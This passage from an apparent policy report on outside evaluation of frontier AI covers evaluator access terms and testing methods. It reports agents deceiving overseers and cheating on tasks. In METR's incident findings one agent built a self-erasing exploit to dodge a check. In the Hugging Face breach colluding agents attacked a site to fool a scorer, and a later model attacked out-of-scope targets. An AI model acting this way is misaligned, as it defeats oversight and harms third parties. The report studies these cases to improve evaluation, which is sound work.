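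| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor update, or a model that poses little risk | Large jump in ability | Release decision depends on the result |

The EU Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. The paper treats AL1 as the minimum under the Code, AL2 as the state of the art and AL3 as more experimental. This is the researchers' interpretation, and they accept that others could read the Code differently. They worked from public information, so some evaluators may have had deeper access than the researchers knew about.

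AL1 is more demanding than "minimum" suggests. The outside evaluators who had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 would not have had enough time to meet it. The paper argues that frontier developers could provide AL2 now because existing safeguards can handle most of its security risks. The case for AL3 is less certain because, as of January, the researchers knew of no outside evaluator who had tried that level of access on a closed model.

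The scheme is for testing dangerous capabilities, and none of its levels includes interviews with staff. A law on compliance audits that copied AL3 would let the auditor study the model's internal calculations, but give it no right to ask an engineer why a safety review was late.

### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had access close to that of its own risk assessment teams. They have company laptops, office space and use of internal systems. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with alignment colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

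Reuters describes three tiers of access:

- In the first tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- In the second tier, they receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators can challenge in public.
- In the third tier, they have employee-like access, with publication rights similar to those in the second.

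METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. SecureBio is in the first tier for its review of the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. It needs approval to publish, which is hard to reconcile with its usual rule that developers can't remove an unfavourable result. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the review. Anthropic is also in talks with other possible evaluators, including Hugging Face.

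Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or safety practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the withheld information. These terms are less restrictive than the ones Anthropic first wanted. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outsiders could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

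The published accounts of the exclusions differ slightly. Reuters lists customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as off limits to METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* gives customer data, privileged information and "certain model architecture details" as grounds for redaction. Withholding information limits an evaluation more than redacting it from the published report, because an evaluator can still use facts that it has seen but may not publish. A statute should therefore list separately what evaluators may not see and what they may not publish, and the first list should be much shorter.

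Excluding model architecture could also rule out some AL3 tests, because studying a model's internal calculations reveals something about how the developer built it.

### OpenAI's four agreements

In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators. Each covers a particular project, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*:

- **Apollo Research** assesses whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. Apollo receives selected models, some of them unreleased, along with training data, records of behaviour that OpenAI has flagged and records of how the company intervened.
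- **METR** carries out two assessments, one of alignment and one of monitoring, which concentrate on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- **Transluce** examines the alignment tests that OpenAI runs on its models late in training, and looks for gaps and possible improvements.
- **Goodfire** works at OpenAI to analyse models during training, partly to help with debugging. OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for this work, though Goodfire will also publish what it discovers.

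Evaluators get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each project needs. These include checkpoints, source code, training and test data, monitoring systems, technical documents and conversations with the responsible engineers. Goodfire specialises in models' internal workings, so its project may be an early trial of AL3 access on a closed model.

Anthropic has given one organisation, METR, broad access, while OpenAI has given four organisations access for specific projects. OpenAI's approach brings in more kinds of expertise and reveals less to each evaluator. However, an evaluator with a fixed project will mostly find problems within that project. METR's team is more likely to come across something nobody assigned it to look for, such as an odd result an employee mentions in conversation. Neither arrangement has run long enough to show how much difference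 this makes.

### What METR found inside four companies

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, was an earlier and wider test of deep access. METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI could deliberately cause harm there.

METR tested the companies' internal models with access to the models' reasoning traces, and reviewed non-public evidence about how the companies controlled their agents. It organised its findings under means (which harmful actions the agents were capable of), motive (why they might try them) and opportunity (whether the company's controls left them room to do so).

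METR's main conclusion was that agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but not one that would be very hard to shut down. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* summarises some of the evidence. METR documented 44 incidents in which agents went beyond their assigned tasks, deceived the people in charge of them, or both. One agent designed an exploit that would erase itself after running, to avoid a check on the files. On METR's hardest tasks, 16% of the successful runs involved cheating. Agents often had permissions comparable to a human employee's, and METR knew of no company that strictly required people to oversee the agents.

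An outsider testing a finished product could have found the cheating, but to judge opportunity, METR needed evidence about permissions and oversight that could only come from inside the companies.

METR wrote a private report for each company before publishing the joint one. Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, which reproduces METR's announcement, explains that the companies could decide which of their non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control. METR stated that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers have to trust METR on this because they can't see what the companies withheld. The report was also a pilot covering one month at four companies that agreed to take part, so it provides little evidence about developers that would refuse.

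METR's *Updates* reports that in-depth tests of the systems Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents found several previously unknown weaknesses at each company. The tests took place in March 2026 for Anthropic and October 2026 for OpenAI.

### Investigating the Hugging Face breach

The July 2026 breach began during a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. Each task asks an agent to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into that way, which means many agents had impossible tasks.

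OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from each other, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate through a shared store of software packages. Over roughly five days they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

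OpenAI brought in three outsiders to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work on OpenAI's premises over three visits. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is Redwood Research's chief scientist. The three took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers.

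#### What the records showed

The messages and reasoning traces showed why the agents had attacked Hugging Face. Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flags. But they had also read the ExploitGym paper, and in their reasoning they assumed that the scorer would check how they had obtained each flag. They looked for ways to fool this check, which led them to attack Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents did so mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. As far as the investigators understood, OpenAI had never implemented the check.

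An investigator with only server logs could easily have concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers. That mistake would have led to the wrong fix, such as better protection for answer keys, when the agents already had the flags.

The investigators' access improved during the investigation. They started with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. After they pointed out that the collection was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. On this third visit they also learned that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in one of the agents' projects, was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work.

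To check how complete the larger collection was, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this they estimated that they had slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board. A statute could require the same check whenever a developer selects the records that an evaluator sees.

#### What stayed out of reach

OpenAI set the scope, which left out several things that a full investigation would need:

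- Earlier incidents during training were out of scope. One OpenAI researcher said that training had taught agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they accepted tasks from each other, but the investigators couldn't pursue this.
- A later break-in, in which agents compromised some of OpenAI's own infrastructure, was also excluded. By 19 July agents had administrator permissions on the system that held the message board, and OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages, but couldn't rule it out.
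- The investigators did not assess OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes, and did not see OpenAI's report before publication.
- OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the public version. It removed some details of how the internal model was trained and used, and limited direct quotations from reasoning traces to thirty.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had AI agents read most of them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They made errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and they tended to describe misbehaviour too charitably. The investigators saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but weren't confident they would have noticed if it had. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had disguised what it was doing, although every case the investigators found was small and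 easy to spot.

METR had estimated in July that a full investigation of causes could take weeks or months. In six days, the outside investigators established what the agents did and much of their reasoning, but did not have time to trace the behaviour back to training. They investigated only one incident. California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI, alleging that the breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro.

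A commenter on the forum LessWrong praised the investigators' work in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* but argued that it wasn't truly independent, because METR and Redwood rely on OpenAI's goodwill for future access and free credits. Wijk and colleagues partly concede this. They write that they were aware of the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their judgement calls about drafting and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions. A legal right to investigate would remove most of this pressure, because investigators would no longer need the developer's invitation.

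### Evaluators are targets too

An evaluator with deep access to several developers is an attractive target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier that year.

In March, attackers got into a researcher's exposed system and stole a key for using public AI models. Over three weeks they used up credits worth about $600,000. METR was slow to notice because its normal tests use enormous amounts of computing power, and the key had no spending limit. The researcher had no access to sensitive information, so the attackers couldn't reach any through that system.

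In May, attackers who may have wanted access to frontier models probed METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff. Around the same time, METR had accidentally left some output from non-public models in a database that people could reach through a flaw in a public website. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw. METR believes the attackers never discovered it.

METR sorts company data into four classes: published material, unpublished work on public models, anything from private models or hidden reasoning, and highly sensitive information such as training methods and release dates. It keeps the last two behind internal barriers. Since the incidents, it has hired a security lead, separated its public websites from its internal systems, and added spending alerts where it can. Apollo Research has a similar policy of sharing sensitive information with as few people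 as practical.

METR had more money and experience than most evaluators, and it still exposed data by accident. A law that grants deep access should therefore require evaluators to meet security standards before developers have to hand anything over. Small evaluators may struggle to afford this, so the developer or a state institute could provide secure computers and workspace to keep sensitive material off the evaluator's own systems.

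### Writing the access clause

Suppose a model fails a set of hacking tasks that an earlier checkpoint passed. The evaluator suspects that the model is deliberately underperforming and asks for records of the training between the two checkpoints. Whether the evaluator gets them depends on how the law defines its access.

The law could require developers to provide whatever is "reasonably necessary" for the evaluation. Illinois uses similar wording for its compliance audits. This can cover requests that legislators did not foresee, which is useful when evaluators are looking for unexpected capabilities. But the developer can dispute what is necessary, and a two-week dispute would use up half of an evaluation lasting 20 working days. To limit delays, the law could require the developer to hand over the records or give written reasons for refusing within two working days, let a named official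 settle disputes quickly, and extend the evaluation by the length of any delay.

Security duties should depend on what access the evaluator requests. Charnock and colleagues list controls that other industries already use, including accounts that expire automatically, logs of who opened which file, and access limited to what a person's role requires. The developer could choose suitable controls from a list like this, but shouldn't be able to refuse a request because it hasn't set those controls up.

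Under a listed minimum, the evaluator in the example gets the records if they are on the list. A list is easy to enforce, and the developer can prepare for it. AL1 or AL2 would be a good starting point for a test before release. The Decoder reports that METR wants incident investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff.

Evaluators should also get access to computing capacity. Wijk and colleagues began with a limit of 40 million tokens a minute and ended with 400 million, and they needed a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its cyber filters to analyse the transcripts. With an ordinary customer's account, they could not practically have got through the records they were allowed to read.

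Lists go out of date, so an agency should be able to add to this one without new legislation. Each item could have its own security rule. For example, evaluators might query a helpful-only model remotely but study its internal workings only on the developer's premises.

Under a parity standard, the evaluator can open any record that the developer's own risk staff can open. METR's access at Anthropic is close to this. The standard doesn't need rewriting as the technology changes, because the evaluator also gets any new internal tool that the risk staff get. It also prevents a developer from claiming that access is too dangerous when dozens of its own employees already have it.

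A developer could get around parity by giving its risk team poor access, or by moving sensitive work to a team with a different name. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter is stricter because it compares evaluators with highly privileged employees who do similar work. A commenter on *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* suggested a simpler rule, under which at least one person at METR must have access to any model that at least ten people at the developer can use. It wouldn't depend on job titles, but it would leave out records and staff.

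Under parity, evaluators should pass the same background checks as employees and work on the company's devices. Their organisation may also be working for a competitor, so they need a restriction that employees don't. The law could bar anyone with employee-like access at one frontier developer from working on another for a fixed period, although a long period would make evaluators even scarcer. The law should also stop developers from using their security logs to track what evaluators are investigating, because a company that can see their searches could prepare its answers before they ask questions.

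A statute can combine the three approaches. A listed minimum would suit routine tests before release, along with a right to request anything else reasonably necessary, so that evaluators can try to explain surprising results. Parity would suit embedded evaluators and periodic assessments of the whole company, because nobody can list in advance everything that will matter.

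## Running a test for dangerous or unexpected capabilities

Once evaluators have access to a model, they can measure an ability already identified as dangerous, such as breaking into a company's network, or search for dangerous abilities that no one has identified. They have a fairly standard procedure for measuring but only partial methods for searching. A law that simply orders an evaluation of "dangerous capabilities" will therefore mostly produce measurements of known ones.

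### From a threat to a task

To measure a capability, evaluators first write a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, how they would do it and where an AI model would help. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual next steps. The evaluators design proxy tasks, which are safe stand-ins for the harmful act, and try to get the model to do them. If the model succeeds, the developer holds it back until the risk has been dealt with. If it fails, people tend to assume it lacks the dangerous ability.

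This assumption is sound only if nobody could do the harm without being able to do the proxy task. Suppose a model fails to write a program that breaks into a certain kind of server. That is reassuring if attackers have to go through the server, but much less so if the model could talk an employee into giving up a password. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators who understand attackers well might be able to justify the assumption for human misuse. They see no clear way to justify it for AI systems acting on their own, which might find ways to cause harm that wouldn't occur to a person.

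Proxy tasks can also be too simple. UK AISI at first tested hacking with adapted public capture-the-flag challenges. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that these lacked realism and complexity and poorly represented defenders who monitor their networks. AISI now also builds simulated networks called cyber ranges. In one, called The Last Ones, the model has to complete a 32-step attack on a company, from reconnaissance to taking over the whole network. AISI estimates that this would take people about 20 hours.

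An outside evaluator can review the design of the tests before the model exists. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) suggests asking whether a quiz on pathogens measures the ability to make a weapon or just knowledge of microbiology, and whether a hacking exercise measures the ability to carry out real attacks or just to solve puzzles.

AISI writes, reviews and approves its experiments and a draft report before it receives a model, mainly because there is little time for quality checks once a launch is close. This also makes it harder to redefine success after seeing the results.

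### Getting the model's best performance

The right elicitation depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) matches the test setup to the claim:

- To show what a model can do, evaluators use the strongest setup that a capable user could reasonably build.
- To compare two models, they keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same, and use the same harness or a fixed set of harnesses.
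- To test safeguards, they use the strongest attack they would expect from the people the safeguards are meant to stop.

A score from a test meant to compare models may understate the most a model can do. For instance, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task on its shorter hacking tasks so that it can compare them over time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that this limit understates what the models can do. When AISI raised the budget on its cyber ranges from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI recommends reporting a result like this as a lower bound.

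The harness also affects how well a model performs on a test. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking tasks when the harness used "compaction", which preserves the important parts of a long interaction as it grows. An evaluator who left out compaction would have underestimated the model's ability on these tasks.

Elicitation can also produce a score that is too high. If evaluators adjust their prompts until a model does well on certain questions and then score it on the same questions, they partly measure their own adjustments. AISI avoids this by using separate tasks for elicitation and scoring.

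Outside evaluators may know techniques that the developer hasn't tried, but the developer has more experience with its own model. OpenAI says it gives evaluators guidance on elicitation and asks them to run at least one baseline through Codex, its coding agent. A law could require evaluators to try both the developer's recommended setup and their own, and report both scores. This would make it harder for a developer to dismiss a low score as the result of poor elicitation or to recommend a weak setup without anyone noticing.

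### How many attempts

AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview ten attempts at The Last Ones. The model completed the attack in three of them and was the first to do so, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Ten attempts are too few to conclude that it succeeds 30% of the time. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with the result, is about 7% to 65%.

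A small number of attempts can also miss an ability. If the true success rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a true success rate of 30%, an evaluator who had time for only three attempts would have had about a 34% chance of seeing them all fail and reporting that the model couldn't complete the attack. With ten attempts, the chance falls to about 3%.

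| True success rate | Chance that 3 attempts all fail | Chance that 10 attempts all fail | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 34% | 3% | 9 |
| 10% | 73% | 35% | 29 |
| 5% | 86% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 97% | 90% | 299 |

Rare successes can still be dangerous if attempts are cheap. Suppose each attempt costs $100 and one in a hundred succeeds. An attacker would pay about $10,000 on average for a success, while an evaluator would need to budget about $30,000 to be 95% sure of seeing one. OpenAI therefore suggests reporting the expected cost of each success as well as the success rate. A real attacker's failed attempts might set off alarms, though, and AISI's simulation had no penalty for that.

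Comparing models also requires more attempts. A later checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier one. If both checkpoints were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 37% of the time (by Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples). The later checkpoint may well be better, since it also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before. But to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30% and 60%, an evaluator would need more than 40 attempts with each checkpoint.

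AISI's published figures for GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones differ. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports 2 successes in 10 attempts, while AISI's later article gives 3 in 10. With only 10 attempts, a difference of one success means very little.

These calculations account only for chance. If the harness lacks a tool that the model needs, all 299 attempts will fail for the same reason. An evaluator with a limited budget may learn more from 30 attempts with each of three good setups than from 90 with one.

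Attempts take time as well as money. If each lasts 15 hours, running 299 of them one after another would take more than six months, so the evaluator needs enough computing capacity to run many at once.

### Scoring and thresholds

Some tasks are easy to score, since the model either retrieved the flag or didn't. For written answers, AISI checks the software's marks against those of human experts. People also need to check some of the successes. METR's estimate for GPT-5.4, for example, fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after reviewers excluded runs in which the model had cheated. (The estimate is of how long a task, measured in human working time, the model can complete half the time.)

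Partial credit can show that an ability is approaching. No model before Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones, so every earlier model would have scored zero on a pass-or-fail test. But on average, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 of the 32 steps and Mythos Preview completed 22. Someone tracking the number of steps completed would have had some warning before the first complete attack.

The evaluators then compare the score with a threshold. AISI wants to define in advance which results cross it, and tests people or other models on the same tasks for comparison. The threshold also needs a rule for uncertain results. Suppose a law sets the limit at finishing The Last Ones in half of attempts. Three successes in ten attempts is below the limit, but the confidence interval extends to 65%, so the result doesn't show that the model is below it. Thirty successes in a hundred would show this, because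 the interval would be about 21% to 40%.

A drafter could require the upper end of the interval to be below the threshold. A weak model that failed all ten attempts would meet this requirement, since the upper end of its interval would be 31%. A developer with a model closer to the limit would have to pay for more attempts, and would have a reason to give the evaluator enough time.

Outside evaluators can also repeat the developer's own tests. This is expensive, so they usually concentrate on results that are surprising, important for safety or close to a threshold, according to the Frontier Model Forum. They sometimes find mistakes in how the developer ran a test, or find that a small change to a prompt changes the score.

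### Stating the uncertainty

AISI's conclusion about Mythos Preview is a good example of how to state a result, because readers can tell which question the test answered. AISI found that the model can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it has access to them. AISI can't be sure whether the model could attack well-defended networks, because the simulation had no active defenders and lacked some common security tools.

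Developers should be similarly careful about good results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

Barnett and Thiergart would make this a legal duty. They want developers to publish and justify every assumption behind a claim that a model is safe, such as "we considered all the ways it could cause harm" or "we got its best performance". Outside experts would review the justifications, and development would stop if the justifications were inadequate. But they also argue that nobody can currently justify many of these assumptions, so a strict version of the rule would probably halt frontier development. A legislature that doesn't want to go that far could still require developers to list their assumptions and submit them to outside review.

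### Testing whether people can use the help

Many proxy tasks test the model alone. If the threat model involves novices, evaluators also need to know whether novices can use the model's help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a real laboratory.

The trial had 153 participants with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet only. The participants worked without guidance for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Their five tasks together stood in for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The people assessing the samples didn't know which participants had AI help.

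The main measure was whether a participant completed all three central tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people did (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%), which is not a significant difference. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the internet group. Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks and estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

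The models may still have helped. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but far fewer people succeeded in both groups, so the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The results do suggest that an average effect larger than about 2.6 times is unlikely for these models and users.

The trial also found a large gap between test scores and practical help. AI models already outscored experts on some biology benchmarks, yet both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. The result may not apply to newer models or more skilled users, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst case.

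Outsiders can contribute a lot to a trial like this because it needs a laboratory, volunteers and independent assessors. It is too slow to run before every release, but a regulator could commission one every year or two and use the results to check whether cheaper tests still predict what people can do.

### Searching for a capability that nobody listed

#### Open-ended red teaming

A test with fixed steps can show only whether the model can follow those steps. Open-ended red teaming gives the model only a goal, so it can also reveal ways to reach that goal that nobody planned.

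In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger defences than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted attack route. The models received only the objective of gaining administrative control of the company's research systems. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, never succeeded.

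The Astra models succeeded by forming hypotheses about the defences, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI hadn't seen this behaviour in any of its earlier ranges, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A test that scored only the steps on a planned route might have missed it.

The result has important limits. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and there was no security team to respond to the attack. A mistake in setting up the network also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. Even this exercise started with a guess about what to look for, since AISI had chosen hacking as the subject.

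#### Broad task suites

Evaluators can also run quick automated tests in many areas and look for surprising scores. AISI's system, which it described as a work in progress, has three tiers. Automated tests take a few days. If they show a worrying increase, AISI spends one to two weeks on customised elicitation and some expert red teaming. A large jump can lead to several weeks of deeper work, which may include trials with people.

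This is a sensible way to use scarce experts, but if the automated tests miss a capability, nobody looks further. AISI has also found that a model's performance can vary greatly between kinds of hacking, so a low score in one area is weak evidence about another. An evaluator could reduce both problems by sending a few randomly chosen areas for deeper testing, regardless of their scores.

#### Reading transcripts

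A score records only whether an agent reached its goal, so evaluators also need transcripts to see what else it did. After an alert prompted an investigation, UK AISI reviewed a full set of 122 runs using automated scanning and expert reading. It found 19 cases, spread across 10 of the runs, in which agents had acted outside the limits of the test. An evaluator who checked only the final scores could have missed all of them.

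People can build a test for a kind of behaviour once they know about it. AISI used information from earlier incidents to test GPT-6 Astra before release, in a simulation with the model's cyber safeguards off. In September 2026 it reported that in 29.2% of runs the model had, without being asked, completed attacks on targets outside the scope of its task. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra still occasionally completed such attacks after AISI made the limits explicit in the instructions.

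Unlike the rates, the transcripts showed that Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

AISI mainly cautioned that Astra may have noticed it was in a simulation and behaved differently. Readers also need the number of runs to judge how precise the percentages are. A test based on past incidents can't be relied on to find a new kind of failure. AISI calls finding failures that earlier models never showed "an urgent and open technical question".

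### Whether capabilities appear suddenly

Evaluators would need to search less if they could predict a new model's capabilities. Researchers have disagreed about how predictable these capabilities are.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei, Yi Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They collected dozens of examples, including simple arithmetic. Smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on it, and scores rose sharply at about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model).

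Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the scoring. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the apparent jumps occurred under two scoring methods that gave no credit for nearly right answers. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how close each answer was, performance improved smoothly with model size.

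A simplified version of The Last Ones shows how this works. Suppose a model has to get all 32 steps right, has the same chance of success at each and can't retry. Its chance of finishing is the chance of success at one step, multiplied by itself 32 times:

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of finishing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 80% | Less than 0.1% |
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 99% | 72% |

An evaluator who counted only complete attacks would see almost no successes and then a sudden jump, even if the model had improved steadily at the individual steps. Wei and colleagues had already noted that all-or-nothing scoring might explain some of their examples.

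The jump still matters to a regulator, because a complete attack harms a company much more than one that stops at step 20. Schaeffer and colleagues give a reason to think evaluators could predict some jumps, but only if they have broken the dangerous task into steps and measured the model's performance on each, which they can't do for an ability that isn't on the list.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by how well they predicted text in pre-training. On some tasks, models performed no better than chance until their text prediction reached a certain level, and then they improved. The pattern remained under scoring that gave partial credit, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain every sudden improvement.

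Schaeffer and a different group of colleagues then studied why scores on multiple-choice tests are so hard to forecast. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), they found that this is partly because a model's score depends on the probability it assigns to each wrong answer as well as to the right one, so forecasters would have to predict both.

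### Forecasting from smaller models

Developers can forecast some abilities well. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's success on a set of programming problems from the results of models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power, according to its 2023 technical report. But the report also described a reasoning task on which performance had fallen as models grew larger, until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

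Fine-tuning may give some additional warning. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Charlie Snell and colleagues fine-tuned small models on tasks the models couldn't yet do. The ability then appeared in weaker models than it otherwise would have. In some cases, the researchers could use these results to predict when ordinary models would gain the ability, even if those models needed up to about four times as much computing power. An outside evaluator could use this method only with fine-tuning access to a developer's smaller models. The evaluator would also have to choose a task first, so the method could not discover an unknown ability.

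Safety plans often depend on a looser kind of forecast, in which the developer looks for precursors, simpler abilities that it expects to appear before the dangerous one, and takes precautions when it sees them. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this assumes the precursors will come first, and early enough for someone to test the model and act. They argue that there's no good way to predict how long the gap will be, or whether there will be one.

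Recent forecasts of hacking ability have been too low. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI warned that its estimates for longer tasks relied on only six tasks of eight hours or more. AISI also spent five months building a test called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, but GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in five hours, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

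These misses are useful because AISI had made testable predictions. A law could require evaluators to record a forecast of a new model's scores in each area before testing it. If a result fell far outside the forecast, the evaluator would automatically get more time and the right to examine areas not in the original plan. A model that does much better than expected in one tested area may also have gained abilities that the plan didn't cover.

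## Why a capability test can give the wrong answer

AISI's forecasts of hacking ability were too low, but evaluators can also misjudge a model they have already tested, through systematic faults as well as chance. Some faults hide an ability the model has, which produces a false negative, while others make a model look more capable than it is.

### The wrong harness

GPT-6 Astra got two very different scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark on one day in September 2026. The benchmark is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. A model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and it scores higher if it needs few actions compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, gives Astra 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter that uses features OpenAI designed for its own models.

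With the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The adapter also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and used compaction to manage long histories. The two runs had different reasoning settings, but this explains almost none of the gap between 62.7% and 99.9%. With the adapter, Astra scored 98.6% at the reasoning setting used in the 62.7% run, and 96.7% with reasoning set to "none". Spending more wouldn't have exposed the problem, since the 62.7% run cost about $26,000 and the 99.9% run about $19,000.

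In July, OpenAI staff wondered why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly on the ARC-AGI-3 games when it was good at mathematics and other games. According to *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), they read records of the model's play and saw that it spent a long time on each move but made little progress. The official test harness was discarding the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

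Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, claims an even larger gain for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, from an official score of 30.16% to 99.95%. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, so it needs an independent check.

These games aren't dangerous, but a hacking test could have the same fault. A regulator might then clear a model that any attacker with a better harness could use for hacking. Evaluators can check for this fault as OpenAI's staff did, by asking why a score is out of line with the model's other results and reading the transcripts. They can also change one setting at a time, because a large jump in the score shows that the first setup was limiting the model's performance.

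Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness and 99.9% with another, so it would have been both below and above a legal limit of 80% on the same day. For a dangerous ability, the law should count the highest score from any reasonable harness, because attackers can choose their own. People can also mix up harnesses when they compare models. The news site TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the standard harness, so it should have been compared with Astra's 62.7%.

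A better harness may also appear months after the evaluation, which is another reason to make developers keep the checkpoints that evaluators tested.

### Tests that models have outgrown

METR's best-known measurement is the 50% time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks and has the model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time people needed. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours is:

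*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

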